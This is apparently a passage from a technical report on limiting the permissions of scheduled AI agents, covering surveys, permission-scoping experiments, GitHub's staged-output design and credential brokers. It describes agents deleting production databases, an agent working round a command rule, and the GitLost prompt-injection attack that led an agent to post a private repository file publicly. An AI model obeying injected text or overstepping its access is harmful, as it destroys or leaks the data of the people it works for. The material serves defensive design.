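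A triggered agent also loses some protection that an interactive one may have. By default, Kiro asks before it acts, but an agent that runs overnight has nobody to ask, so its author must either approve a type of action in advance or leave the agent unable to perform it. Crane told ABC News that "every tool we've built is for a human in the loop". His own case suggests that having a person nearby is not much of a safeguard by itself, since nobody could have intervened in the nine seconds the deletion took.

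A person nearby can still help after the mistake. Crane contacted Railway within 10 minutes of discovering the loss. If a scheduled agent deletes a volume at 6 p.m. on a Friday and nobody checks until 9 a.m. on Monday, 63 hours will have passed and Railway's 48-hour period will be over. Customers would probably report a missing production database sooner, but they would not report a missing archive or a volume that the company uses only at month-end.

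Triggered agents also run more often, so a mistake that is unlikely in any single run can become likely over a year. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of making a destructive mistake in each run, and that the runs are independent. A developer who starts it 200 times a year has about a 2% chance of seeing such a mistake. If a schedule starts it every hour, it runs 8,760 times a year and the chance rises to about 58%. A team that puts a familiar agent on a schedule should therefore assume that it will eventually make a bad request, and choose a token that keeps the damage tolerable.

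Both incidents involved mistakes, but a triggered agent may also act on a prompt injection. A confused agent may happen to pick a harmless target, such as an unused test volume, while an attacker can look for the most valuable one. This makes permissions the agent's task doesn't need more dangerous, because an attacker can use them to reach data unrelated to the task.

### Surveys of access and incidents

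Individual cases cannot show whether organisations with narrower permissions have fewer incidents overall. The most direct evidence comes from a survey by Teleport, which sells identity and access management software. In December 2025, Eleven Market Research interviewed 205 senior infrastructure and security leaders for the survey, at organisations with 500 to more than 10,000 employees. Teleport (2026) reported an incident rate of 76% among organisations whose AI systems had too many privileges, and 17% among those that gave AI only the privileges needed for the task.

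Teleport describes this as 4.5 times as many incidents, but the percentages show how many organisations reported an incident, not how many incidents each one had. They also include suspected incidents. Pitts (2026) reports in *2026 Research* that 35% of respondents had confirmed an AI-related incident and another 24% suspected one but could not confirm it.

Respondents were also asked whether AI systems often have more access than a person in the same role would get. Pitts reports that 51% answered "Yes, slightly" and 19% "Yes, significantly", a total of 70%. The announcements do not give the sizes of the two groups that Teleport compared, but we can estimate them from its percentages. If everyone belongs to one group or the other, and *x* is the share with too many privileges, then 76*x* + 17(1 − *x*) = 59, the overall percentage with a confirmed or suspected incident, so *x* ≈ 0.71.

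That is so close to 70% that Teleport may have put everyone who answered "yes" in the first group and everyone else in the second. If so, an AI system with the same access as an engineer would count as having least privilege, even if it could reach far more than its task required. The second group would contain about 60 organisations, of which about 10 reported an incident. A gap of 59 percentage points is still unlikely to be due to chance.

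Narrower access did not necessarily cause the lower rate, although Pitts writes that least privilege can reduce incident rates "by up to 4.5x". Organisations that use AI for more ambitious work may give it more access and also have more opportunities for something to go wrong. A security team may also have answered that its AI had too much access because it had already had an incident. Teleport says that access predicted incidents better than the sophistication of the AI or the maturity of the organisation, but its announcements do not include the supporting analysis.

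In the same survey, organisations that relied heavily on static credentials, such as passwords and long-lived tokens, had an incident rate of 67%, against 47% for those that relied on them less. This fits the PocketOS case. But organisations that felt confident about their use of AI also had a higher rate than the others, 72% against 33%. Confidence probably does not cause most incidents directly. More likely, confident organisations use AI more widely, and the same could be true of those that give it broad access.

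The survey also records whether an organisation had an incident but not how much data or money it lost, so it does not measure the effect in the reach calculation. A narrow token could still produce the pattern Teleport found, because when a service refuses a bad request, there may be nothing to report as an incident. But the survey cannot show whether incidents were smaller in organisations with narrower access.

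InfoQ's *Teleport Report Finds Over-Privileged AI Systems Linked to Fourfold Rise* (2026) cites a second survey, by Lumos Identity, in which 96% of organisations had an identity-related incident within a year and 55% named excessive privilege as a contributing factor. This survey adds little because it covers identity incidents in general and, with almost every organisation reporting one, barely allows a comparison between broad and narrow access.

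Teleport's results apply to companies, unlike most of the open-source data. But Infosecurity Magazine's *Over-Privileged AI Drives 4.5 Times Higher Incident Rates* reports that Teleport's definition of AI in infrastructure included chat tools for operations staff, compliance automation and incident detection as well as agents. The survey gives no separate rate for triggered agents. It also left out organisations with fewer than 500 employees, so a business like PocketOS would probably have been too small to take part.

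## How narrowly can an agent's permissions be set?

Platforms can limit which resources an agent can access, what it can do with them, in which environments, and for how long. Some also check the details of each request or hide part of the data that comes back. Setting such a limit often takes only a few lines of configuration, but it is harder to know in advance what an agent will need. A poorly chosen limit can block useful work or leave the agent with access it could misuse.

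An experiment can isolate the effect of a narrower token, which Teleport's survey could not do. In *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, Hagverdiyev (2026) gave five small language models tasks involving files, calendars, email and payments, then showed them text containing a malicious instruction. For example, an agent summarising a file might read an instruction to delete it. Hagverdiyev recorded the request each model made next and sent it to the service four times, once with a broad token and three times with permissions that covered only the task.

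With the broad token, the service carried out a harmful request in 8.9% to 37.8% of cases, depending on the model. With the narrow permissions, it carried out none. That zero follows from the definition of harmful, because a request counted only if it went beyond the task's permissions, and the narrow permissions refuse exactly those requests. A more informative result is that the models made 2,054 requests outside their tasks, and 1,649 of them succeeded with the broad token. The narrow permissions blocked such requests but did not make the models any harder to fool. Hagverdiyev also wrote the permissions for each invented task by hand, whereas a company has to set them for work it cannot fully predict.

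### Resource, operation and lifetime

GitHub lets an organisation choose which resources and operations a token covers, but fixes the token's lifetime at one hour. The organisation first installs a GitHub App, an integration with its own identity. The app can then request a token and specify its permissions and the repositories it covers (up to 500). An agent that sorts bug reports could have a token that only lets it read the code and edit the issues of one repository.

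GitHub's older "classic" personal tokens are far broader. According to GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens*, a classic token gives access to every repository its holder can open in their organisations, and to all their personal ones. In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) consider a coding assistant that needs only two read-only tools to summarise the open issues in one repository. A classic token with full repository access lets it use about 40 tools in every repository the user can reach, and 16 of those tools can make changes.

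Limiting an agent to certain repositories does not protect those repositories from it. If the bug-sorting agent could also write code, it could still damage the one project it had access to. Limiting an agent's operations can also leave some risk, since an agent that can read private code and post public comments could publish the code in a comment.

The effect of a limit also depends on whether it applies to the agent's commands or to its credential. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* gives some of the company's own command rules for Codex, its coding agent. One allows Codex to view and list pull requests, and another allows it to inspect Kubernetes, a system for running software across many servers. The credential behind a command may allow more than the rule does, so an agent that may not use one command can sometimes get the same result with another, as the agent in Khelifi and colleagues'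 logs did when it published its summary anyway. With a read-only token, GitHub would refuse the change whichever command the agent used.

A short lifetime helps most with tokens that people have forgotten, like the one the PocketOS agent found in an unrelated file. It helps much less during a run, since even a one-hour token leaves ample time for a deletion that takes nine seconds. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) adds that a token may outlast its task or expire halfway through a long one. A token with narrow permissions can also be long-lived. GitHub offers "fine-grained" personal tokens that never expire, unless the organisation forbids this, though it suggests that people building automations use an app instead.

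### Environment, argument and data returned

Railway's environment tokens can keep an agent that works in staging away from production. Codex's cloud service applies a similar limit to network access. According to OpenAI's *Cloud environments*, Codex works in a container, and each saved configuration for that container, called an environment, has its own internet setting, which is off by default. Without a connection, the agent cannot reach a production database elsewhere, even if it finds the password, but it also cannot fetch the logs related to an alert. Once someone allows a site, the agent can send data there. Even without internet access, it could copy a secret into the code it hands back.

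*Beyond OAuth* (2026) gives the example of transferring $100 to Bob. An ordinary permission to make transfers doesn't limit the request's arguments, which are details such as the amount and recipient. It also covers other amounts and recipients, so the agent gets a broad permission even when its task is completely specific.

*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes a gateway, sold by AWS, that intercepts each of an agent's tool calls and checks the call and its arguments against the organisation's rules before allowing it. The rules sit outside the agent's code, so the agent's output cannot override them. In one AWS example, a rule lets an agent issue refunds only below $500.

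That rule would not stop 20 refunds of $499, because it checks only the inputs to the current call. AWS has since added rules that consider earlier events in a session, but these are easy to get wrong. In a case described by InfoQ (2026), an agent with a $5,000 limit requests three transfers of $2,000 at the same moment. A rule that adds up completed transfers allows all three, because none has finished when the rule is applied, whereas one that adds up requested transfers blocks the third. Such rules also need a record of past events, can slow down as the record grows, and do not work with AWS's tools for formally analysing simpler rules. If each run of a triggered agent counts as a new session, the rules would not add up refunds across runs.

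Limits on returned data are harder to find. An AWS rule that checks only inputs cannot inspect results, but it could cap the number of rows a search tool may request. The agent could still repeat the search. *OpenAI Codex*, from Phase, which makes software for storing passwords and keys, recommends masking these secrets so that the agent sees only a placeholder. The agent can still delete a secret it cannot read, or start a program that uses it.

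An agent may also pass part of its work to a second agent. Surapani and colleagues propose narrowing the permissions again at that point, so that a second agent asked only to summarise does not inherit the first agent's permission to write.

### Keeping credentials away from the agent

If a token is issued at the start of each run, there is no token for an agent or a thief to find between runs. When the trigger fires, a trusted program outside the agent's session identifies itself to GitHub and requests a token for a named repository and set of permissions. It passes only that token to the session.

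The trusted program needs its own credential to do this, a problem Surapani and colleagues call the "bootstrap paradox". They recommend separating the identity that requests access from the permission to act. Anyone with a GitHub App's private key can create tokens for everything the app is allowed to access, so the agent should never be able to read the key.

A short-lived token limits how long an agent has to make a mistake, but the mistake can still be large if the token is broad. By default, a token that GitHub issues for an app covers every repository the app's installation can reach and carries all of the app's permissions. A team can narrow both in the token request.

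Some credentials can be kept out of the agent's session. An agent cannot misuse a token that it has no way to find or use, however capable it is and whatever malicious messages it receives. Written instructions cannot guarantee this. In Codex's cloud service, OpenAI makes secrets available to the setup script and removes them before the agent starts. This works for a password that the script needs to download software, provided the script does not leave a copy behind.

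It doesn't work for a program that needs its keys throughout the run. In a forum post, *Codex best practices for persistent secrets*, a user said that their code called several AI models and needed the keys for as long as the container ran. Storing the keys as ordinary environment variables would probably solve the problem, but would also let the agent read them.

OpenAI recommends using a credential broker where possible, which is a program outside the agent's environment that adds the secret to approved outgoing requests. The agent can have a request sent but cannot copy the secret and use it elsewhere. It can still misuse any request the broker approves, so the broker needs narrow rules too. If a credential has to be in the environment, it can be given very few permissions. OpenAI warns that code written by an agent can read the key that connects an environment to its service, and it limits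 the key to making that connection.

### Permissions by role and by task

Most organisations set permissions by role, so everyone in a job has the same access whatever they are working on. Task-based permissions cover one piece of work and expire when it is finished. Surapani and colleagues give the example of a "support assistant" role, whose permissions ought to vary with the customer, the state of the ticket and the sensitivity of the data. Organisations settled on roles because changing a person's access for every task would take too much of other people's time.

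A triggered agent usually has one purpose, so a team can give it narrower permissions than an engineer's role would carry. But its needs can be hard to predict. An agent that responds to alerts may need the payment logs one night and the database settings the next. Teams often grant too many permissions even when needs are predictable. Parkinson and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows had more permissions than they needed, though those workflows predate today's agents.

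Noyan (2026) argues in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* that agents make task-based permissions practical. An agent's task arrives as text, so a program can read it and choose the permissions before work begins.

### How well can a program predict what a task needs?

Noyan tested this on 600 written tasks from an invented company with six departments. A language model labelled each task with the minimum permissions it requires, from a set of 15 that includes reading a database and sending external email. The model's labels closely matched those of an expert who labelled tasks independently.

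The experiment compared two kinds of limit. One was a fixed list of permissions for each department, which represents access by role. The other was a classifier, a small language model with 355 million parameters that predicts from a task's description which permissions the task needs. Noyan trained it on 500 of the tasks and tested it on the other 100. When both limits applied, the agent got a permission only if both allowed it.

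Noyan sorted the permissions into three tiers by risk and gave them 3, 2 or 1 points. There are four in the top tier, eight in the middle and three at the bottom, so an agent with every permission scores

4 × 3 + 8 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 31.

A task that receives one permission from each of the top two tiers scores 3 + 2 = 5. The limit has then removed 26 of the 31 points, or about 84% of the exposure. The averages across the 100 test tasks were:

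| Limit | Points removed, out of 31 | Exposure removed |
|---|---|---|
| Department list only | 8.65 | 27.9% |
| Classifier only | 26.11 | 84.2% |
| Both | 26.15 | 84.4% |

Nearly all of the reduction came from the classifier. Adding the department lists raised that reduction only slightly, from 84.2% to 84.4%. The difference came from two tasks, and in both the list removed a permission the task needed.

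This happens because the score rises with every permission removed, including those removed wrongly. An agent with no permissions would score 100%. The result therefore has to be read alongside the share of tasks that lost a permission they needed, which was 21% in the main comparison and 23% when the department lists applied too. Before the experiment, Noyan had decided that a system fit for use should keep this share below 10% and meet a standard for precision. No version of the classifier met both conditions.

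Adjusting the classifier mostly reduced one kind of error while increasing the other. The strictest setting denied a needed permission to 27% of tasks and granted an average of 0.42 points of unneeded access. The loosest denied a needed permission to 16% and granted 0.97 points. In the main comparison, Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger commercial model, denied a needed permission to 11% of tasks but granted 1.12 points of unneeded access, compared with 0.63 for Noyan's classifier.

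Noyan blames the permissions more than the classifier. A single permission to read the database covers both harmless and sensitive records, and it accounted for 34% of the risk from unneeded grants. The scores support this view, since at the setting used in the table, the classifier alone left the average task with 4.89 points, of which only 0.53 were unneeded. Even a perfect classifier could not remove the other 4.36 points, because the tasks required that access. Reducing them would take finer permissions or checks on individual requests.

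The comparison with an agent that holds all 15 permissions also favours the classifier, since a company would probably start from something like the department lists. Those lists leave 22.35 points, of which the classifier removes 78.3%. That is still a large reduction, but no agent carried out any of the tasks, and the classifier had trained on the same six departments. A team with a few stable automations could use the classifier's predictions as a first draft and correct the errors by hand, but if an agent's work changes with every alert, new errors would appear each night.

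### When narrow permissions interrupt work

When an agent lacks a permission it needs, a developer working with it can grant the permission in seconds, but a scheduled run may stop before finishing. A team that keeps finding unfinished work may give the agent a broader token.

Asking a person to approve each action is a weak safeguard, even when someone is available. Parkinson and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts. Surapani and colleagues warn that frequent requests lead people to approve mechanically or to choose options that save their approval for future requests. Agents also do not reliably choose the least powerful tool that would work. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test of 11 agents across 544 scenarios, in which six of the agents chose a more powerful tool than necessary more than 30% of the time.

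After a refusal, the models in Hagverdiyev's experiment got one more attempt and continued safely in 54% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the type of limit. But stopping without using a tool counted as safe, and the experiment did not check whether the model finished its task.

Parkinson and colleagues propose a compromise called elastic least privilege. The agent starts with a small set of permissions and can temporarily add more, up to a maximum that its owner sets in advance. Each added permission expires automatically and uses points from a budget that refills over time. The agent can see how many points permissions require while it plans, so it can choose an approach that uses fewer.

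In their example, permission to read has a weight of 1, to write 3 and to administer 9. The price also rises as the agent approaches a forbidden combination of three things: untrusted text, sensitive data, and a way to change something or send data out. If φ is the share of that combination the agent has already acquired, then

cost per minute = (sum of the weights) ÷ (1 − φ).

Suppose an agent has read public bug reports, which are untrusted, and now has to repair a public project. Reading the code uses 1 ÷ (1 − 1/3) = 1.5 points a minute. Write access adds a second element of the combination, so reading and writing together use (1 + 3) ÷ (1 − 2/3) = 12 points a minute. An agent that reads for six minutes, adds write access for six more and then gives up both permissions uses 93 points, including a small addition for repeated requests. Holding both permissions for 20 minutes from the start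 would use 240.

The paper also discusses an attack in which a bug report contains instructions for the agent to collect private code and publish it. The agent borrows access to eight private repositories before the budget runs out. It cannot publish anything, because that would complete the forbidden combination, and no budget permits the third element. The ban continues after the loans expire, since the agent may still have the code in its working text.

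These figures come from a short simulation with invented settings, and the authors accept that agents may ignore the prices. The design is also an imperfect fit for triggered agents. When the budget cannot cover a request, the system asks the owner, and in the example this question lapses after 30 minutes, so an overnight run would probably get no answer. The ban on publishing assumes that the agent's memory disappears when the session ends. An automation that keeps notes between runs, as Cursor's can, might carry private data into a new session where the system has no record of it.

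### When someone manipulates the task description

If a program grants whatever a task description seems to require, anyone who can change the description can change the permissions. Noyan acknowledges that the classifier would grant too much if an attacker had altered the description. All the test tasks were legitimate, so the experiment did not measure how often such an attack would work. Surapani and colleagues raise the same concern about the method in *Beyond OAuth*, which also derives an agent's authority from the text of its task.

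Triggered agents are more exposed to manipulation of their permissions because the event often supplies part of the task. A stranger could write a bug report so that the repair seems to require access to the customer database. A team could avoid this by calculating permissions only from the automation's saved instructions and ignoring the text of the event. The permissions would then be broader, since they would have to cover every event the automation might handle.

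A role limit is useful because it does not depend on the description. Even if an attacker fooled Noyan's classifier completely, the department lists would still limit average exposure to 22.35 of 31 points. Noyan also tried fixed rules against risky pairs of permissions, such as reading the database and making web requests. While the classifier was working, these rules removed no further permissions. Without the classifier, they reduced the permissions of three departments by 11.5% to 13.6%, but blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks.

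Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 would never have used both permissions in the pair, but were blocked because the rules took effect before each task began. Noyan therefore suggests applying the rules only when an agent that has used one permission tries to use the other, but has not tested this version.

### When harmless permissions combine

Reviewing permissions one at a time can miss what they allow together. Surapani and colleagues describe a company agent that reads records, tickets, messages and code changes. Access to each source may be acceptable on its own, but the combination may let the agent infer commercially sensitive information that no single source contains.

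The permissions can also belong to different agents. Parisel (2026) points out in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* that an agent with no access to sensitive data may still have the power to approve another agent's access. An agent can also influence others by writing something they read. In the .NET project, for example, someone who misled the agent that reports on failed tests might affect the repairs another agent makes, even though the reporting agent doesn't need to change code.

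Parisel proposes a way to find these connections before the agents start work. The organisation arranges its resources in a tree of divisions, departments and systems. It then calculates the distance between any two resources as

distance = F × 2^−(2D + 1),

where D is the depth of the lowest branch that contains both, and F runs from 1 to 2 according to their sensitivity. Resources in distant parts of the organisation therefore score higher than those in the same department.

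Next, the organisation checks whether each agent can write something another agent reads or communicate with it directly. If either is true and their permissions span at least a chosen distance, it draws an arrow from one agent to the other. It then follows the arrows to look for dangerous arrangements, such as an agent that can influence whoever approves its access.

In Parisel's invented company, one agent writes finance reports and submits evidence to a review queue. A second agent reads the queue and decides whether to release something to the first. The second can also read engineering's deployment policy. Finance and engineering share a branch at depth 1, and the resources have a sensitivity of 1.75, so the distance is 1.75 × 2^−3 ≈ 0.219. That just reaches the company's threshold. The model flags the pair because the first agent could manipulate a decision about its own access, a risk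 that a review of either agent alone might miss.

An arrow means only that influence is possible. The organisation chooses the threshold and decides which approvals count. A low threshold could flag many harmless pairs, while a high one could miss a real danger. Parisel has not tested the method on a real company or a real attack, and it is most useful for choosing which arrangements people should examine.

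The work also grows quickly with the number of agents, because each can influence every other. A small team with three agents has 3 × 2 = 6 possible connections and could check them on paper, while an organisation with 50 agents has 50 × 49 = 2,450. Parisel recommends repeating the analysis whenever permissions, resources or approval rules change.

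## How can an agent's changes be held for checking before they take effect?

An agent without permission to change anything can still write out a proposed change, such as the text of a comment or a set of code edits. A separate program then checks the proposal and makes the change with its own credential, which covers only that kind of change. If the agent makes a mistake or follows an outsider's instructions, the program can refuse the change. Staging changes this way can stop a bad deletion before it happens, whereas Railway's 48-hour recovery period helps a company afterwards.

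Staging does not limit what an agent reads. The agent can read anything its credentials allow before a program checks its request, so a company still has to restrict that access in advance.

### How GitHub separates the request from the change

GitHub's *Under the hood* explains how its Agentic Workflows hold an agent's changes for checking, and why an ordinary GitHub Actions job was a poor place to run an agent. Everything in such a job normally shares the same access, so an agent could read stored passwords and send them to any website. GitHub designed Agentic Workflows assuming that agents would try to do this.

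Before the agent starts, another job cleans the text of the event that triggered the run. According to GitHub's *Security Architecture*, it neutralises HTML tags, shortens very long messages and replaces links to sites the author has not approved. This removes some of the ways to hide malicious content, but an instruction in ordinary English would pass through unchanged.

The agent then runs in a container with a read-only token. It needs compilers and other programs from the host machine, so GitHub gives it read-only access to most of the machine's files and hides some folders behind empty ones. A firewall lets the agent contact only approved sites.

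The agent also needs a key to use its AI model. GitHub keeps this key in a separate container, a proxy that adds the key to each request before passing it on. Another container holds the credentials for the agent's tools. Like the credential broker that OpenAI recommends, the proxy stops the agent from copying the key but not from using it. GitHub warns against relying on the proxy to distinguish the agent from other code in the agent's container. A malicious program there could probably spend the team's money on the model, although Rojas reports a default limit of $10 per run.

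To post a comment, the agent calls a tool that adds the request to a file of pending changes. The request stays there until the agent has finished, so the agent cannot see whether it succeeded and try something else if it failed. GitHub's *Safe Outputs*, the reference for these settings, describes some workarounds. The agent can use a temporary name for an issue that does not exist yet, and it can make one request conditional on the success of another. But GitHub does not reverse requests that succeeded, so a run that fails partway can leave some of its changes in place.

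Fixed rules determine which of the agent's requests may go ahead. Whoever sets up the agent lists the types of change it may request, such as comments or pull requests, and can set a maximum number for each. Other rules remove links to unapproved sites and text that looks like a password. Ordinary code applies all of these rules, so a message that fools the agent doesn't affect them.

A second AI agent also checks the requests for leaked secrets, malicious code and breaches of policy. It sees the pending changes, the first agent's instructions and any code that agent wrote. It has no write permission and can only pass or fail the run. By default it uses the same AI engine as the first agent, so a message that misled one might also mislead the other. Authors can add conventional scanners, including one that searches for passwords.

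If the requests pass, a separate job carries them out. Its token should have only the permissions those changes need, so a job that creates issues cannot edit code. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) expresses the central rule as

permissions of the agent's job ∩ write permissions = ∅,

which means that the two sets have nothing in common. The specification also requires the agent's job to pass its requests on as stored files, without any access to the other job's credentials. Someone who takes over the agent can therefore put anything in the buffer but cannot reach the token that acts on it.

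The specification is a working draft, and GitHub has not yet supplied a full set of tests for it. It describes how the system should behave but does not measure how often the checks catch a bad request. It also lists remaining risks, such as an agent writing something inappropriate that stays within every limit, or a password in an unfamiliar format getting past the filters.

### An example with one comment and a few labels

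A workflow from Apache, the foundation behind many open-source projects, uses these limits to sort incoming issues. The agent may request one comment and up to three labels from a list of seven that includes "bug", "documentation" and "question". In a later version, which runs on weekdays, the agent's job only has permission to read issues. The instructions come from GitHub's own project, and the workflow file records their exact version, as Khelifi and colleagues recommend for borrowed instructions.

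Suppose a stranger submits a crash report containing instructions for the agent, and the agent follows all of them. Under the limits in the earlier version, its requests would have these effects:

| What the agent tries to do | What limits it | Effect on the project |
|---|---|---|
| Close 40 other issues | The author did not allow it to close issues | None |
| Post an advertisement five times | Limit of one comment, and a filter on links | One comment without its link |
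| Add the label "approved" | The list of seven labels | None |
| Add the label "documentation" | Nothing | One wrong label |

A maintainer could clean this up in a minute. With direct write access to issues, the agent could have closed all 40.

Under GitHub's current rules, the label limit in Apache's file counts requests, and each request can carry up to 10 labels by default. Three requests could therefore carry 30 labels, enough to put all seven permitted labels on one issue. To allow at most three labels, an author now has to allow one request and set a separate limit of three labels per request.

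Even a permitted label or comment can start other workflows or agents. Some projects run a workflow when a particular label appears, and GitHub suggests blocking such labels. Some agents start when a comment mentions them by name, and GitHub's filter leaves the first 10 such mentions unchanged unless the author lowers the limit. A triage agent with almost no permissions might therefore start a more powerful agent and supply part of its instructions.

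GitHub's *Example* of automated repository maintenance uses this kind of connection. A triage agent reads everything that strangers submit but can only do light work such as labelling and commenting. The agents that edit code run after it has classified the report. The agent most exposed to strangers' text therefore doesn't have the most powerful permissions, although the agents that edit code may still read that text.

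### Settings that weaken or strengthen the separation

GitHub's checks cover only changes that pass through the buffer, and InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) notes that they do not cover changes made through direct write permissions or custom jobs. A custom job can take the agent's output and do whatever its author programmed, using any credentials the author gave it.

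The buffer also does not guarantee that a person sees the change. A workflow author can require a reviewer before the write jobs run, but can also let a workflow merge pull requests automatically once they meet certain conditions. GitHub labels this automatic merging experimental.

According to the reference, an agent on GitHub may create one issue per run even if the author declares nothing, and anyone can read that issue if the repository is public. This default is an exception to the rule in GitHub's maintenance example that authors must declare every kind of change. A team that wants an agent to publish nothing has to turn this default off.

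If the second AI agent blocks a run, someone with administrator or maintainer access can still apply the pending changes later, as if the run had succeeded. This is useful after a false alarm, but it removes a safeguard if the person does not read the changes first.

A team can start a new automation in staged mode, which shows what the agent would have changed without changing anything. An author can stage only some types of change, so an agent might post real comments while its pull requests remain previews. The team could read a few weeks of previews before giving the write job any permissions.

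Small teams can also use Agentic Workflows, which Rojas reports is available on GitHub's Free, Team and Enterprise plans. Several of the identity controls from Cursor and Hugging Face, however, require an enterprise plan.

### Branches, drafts and deployment plans

A separate branch is a simpler way to hold back an agent's changes. Claude Code routines use "claude/" branches by default, which keep their work out of the main code until someone merges it. Anthropic's service enforces this limit but the routine's credential does not, so without the service's limit the routine could push wherever its creator can.

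Code on a reserved branch can have effects before anyone merges it. Many projects test every branch automatically, which runs the agent's code. If the tests have access to a password, so does that code.

GitHub does not let anyone merge a draft pull request until someone marks it as ready. According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)*, Agentic Workflows creates pull requests as drafts by default and enforces this as a policy, so the agent cannot override it. The default limit is one pull request per run. A workflow author can also protect particular files, and if the agent changes them, the system opens an issue for people to review.

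The size of the change is limited to 4,096 KB by default, or about 100,000 lines of code at 40 characters a line. A team that expects people to read the agent's changes should set a much lower limit.

A pull request shows edits to files, but a reviewer may not be able to tell how those edits will affect running systems. Changing one word in a settings file can cause a deployment tool to delete a database and create a new one. Terraform and similar tools can compare the settings with the existing systems and list what they would create, change or destroy. An agent generally needs only read access to produce this list, and a separate job with write access can make the changes. A decision to "delete and recreate" an environment, like the one reported at Amazon, would appear on the list before it was carried out.

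These lists can go out of date. If an agent produces one at 2 a.m. and an engineer approves it at 9 a.m., someone else may have changed the systems in between. Terraform can save the list, and it won't apply it if Terraform's record of the systems has changed since. Long lists are also hard to check, because a reviewer could easily miss one deletion among 200 harmless changes. The deployment job can automatically reject any list that would destroy a database.

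### When a test environment protects production

A team can also let an agent make real changes in a separate copy of the product. The agent can restart services, run commands and delete data there without affecting customers. This is more informative than a preview because the team can see whether the change works.

An agent in an environment labelled "test" or "staging" can still change production, as the PocketOS agent did, if the environment contains a credential that works in production.

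Such credentials can easily end up in a test environment. A developer might create the environment by copying production's settings file and leave the real payment key in it, so that a routine test charges customers' cards. The test machine might also run under a role that has access to both environments, so the agent could reach production without finding a password.

To check for this, a team can list every credential the agent could find or use in the test environment, including those in the repository and the machine's own role, and work out what each one can do outside that environment. The environment fully protects production only if none of the credentials can do anything outside it. Blocking the network connection to the production database helps, but it would not stop an agent from deleting the database through a hosting company's public API.

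In October, GitHub (2026) released a sandbox for Copilot that can limit which files, networks and GitHub credentials the agent's commands may use. Companies can set limits that their developers cannot weaken. The sandbox runs on developers' own machines, so it mainly applies to agents that a person has started.

A team that runs triggered agents with Agentic Workflows can similarly store the production key in a protected environment that only the write jobs use. The agent's job then cannot obtain the key, and GitHub can require a reviewer's approval or a waiting period before giving the write jobs access to it.

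The test environment also needs its own data. If a team copies customer records into it, an agent could leak them without touching production.

### GitLost, a leak through a permitted comment

Holding back an agent's changes does not prevent a leak if the agent can read private information and the rules allow it to publish text. In July 2026, Levi, in *GitLost*, described how researchers at Noma Security, which sells security software for AI agents, had made a workflow built with GitHub Agentic Workflows disclose the contents of a private repository. The workflow started when someone or something assigned an issue, and the agent could:

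- read the title and text of issues in a public repository, where outsiders can write them
- read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones
- post a public comment in reply

Someone with no access to the organisation could submit an issue that leads the agent to copy a private file into its comment. The workflow's permissions let the agent read untrusted text, read sensitive data and send that data out, a combination that Parkinson and colleagues' system forbids.

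The rules on changes were unlikely to stop this comment, because the author had allowed the agent to post comments. The private file was a README, the introductory document in a repository, so it probably contained nothing that looked like a password. The comment could therefore go through the buffer and the write job just as a useful reply would. Levi reports that GitHub also had guardrails against this kind of leak, but they failed.

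The researchers used their own test repositories, so they showed that the leak was possible but not that any company had lost code this way. Their result still applies more directly to triggered agents than the PocketOS and AWS incidents do, because an event started the run. In the test, an automation assigned the issue. A maintainer assigning it by hand might have noticed something odd, but Levi reports that the attack also worked with other triggers.

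### Was the design or the configuration at fault?

SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection* described GitLost as a flaw in GitHub's product, as Noma had. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* instead attributed it to a workflow with too many permissions and a failed guardrail.

GitHub's position is unclear. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reported that the company had not responded to The Register, a technology news site, or added a note that Noma proposed for its documentation, warning teams about sharing keys between repositories. Forkast reported that GitHub had issued no security advisory or public statement but had updated its documentation, presumably after The Next Web's article appeared.

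GitHub's *Security Architecture* lists wrongly allocated permissions among the failures that staging changes cannot prevent. By that standard, the workflow's author made the mistake. The token that GitHub issues for a job does not give access to an organisation's other private repositories, so someone had to supply a broader one. Without that broader token, the same issue could not have led the agent to disclose the private file.

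The configuration was therefore the immediate cause, but the design was also partly at fault. GitHub built the system assuming that an agent might act maliciously, and used fixed rules to control what the agent could change. But once the workflow's author had allowed access to private repositories, keeping their contents out of a public comment depended largely on the model's judgement. The system could have detected the dangerous combination of private access and public comments from the workflow's settings and blocked the workflow from running.

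Forbidding agents to read several repositories would not suit everyone. In its announcement of the public preview, GitHub quoted the online car dealer Carvana, a customer that valued the tool partly for making changes across multiple repositories.

GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes a more selective rule from GitHub's research group. The system gives the agent and each place it might write to a secrecy label, which is a set of tags. The agent may write somewhere only if

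agent's secrecy tags ⊆ destination's secrecy tags,

meaning that the destination has every tag the agent has. Suppose an agent working with private payments code has the label {payments}. It can comment on an issue in the payments repository, which has the same tag. A public issue has no tags, so the system refuses the comment, whatever the agent has read and however harmless the text looks.

A second kind of label, for integrity, records how much the system trusts a piece of text. For example, a review comment from one of the project's collaborators counts as approved. An author can set a minimum level to keep less trusted text away from the agent. A minimum level could have blocked the outsider's issue in GitLost. But a public triage agent has to read reports from strangers, so it would have to rely on the secrecy rule.

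The general release in October also added what Rojas calls "enclaves", which GitHub designed to prevent leaks in workflows that span several repositories.

Teams can also avoid the problem with ordinary permissions. Noma recommends giving agents only the access they need and limiting what they can disclose publicly, according to InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026). For example, a company could use one agent to answer strangers' reports, with access only to the public repository, and another to read private code and write only to private repositories. An outsider might still mislead the first agent, but it would have no private code to publish.

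## Who may start a run, and who must approve the result?

A team can require approval before an agent's run starts, during the run, before someone merges the agent's code, or before that code goes live. Someone who approves later can see more of the work, but by then the agent has had more time to cause harm.

| Approval point | What the approver can see | What has to wait | What the approver cannot catch |
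|---|---|---|---|
| Before the run | The event, who caused it and the agent's instructions | The whole run | Anything the agent decides to do later |
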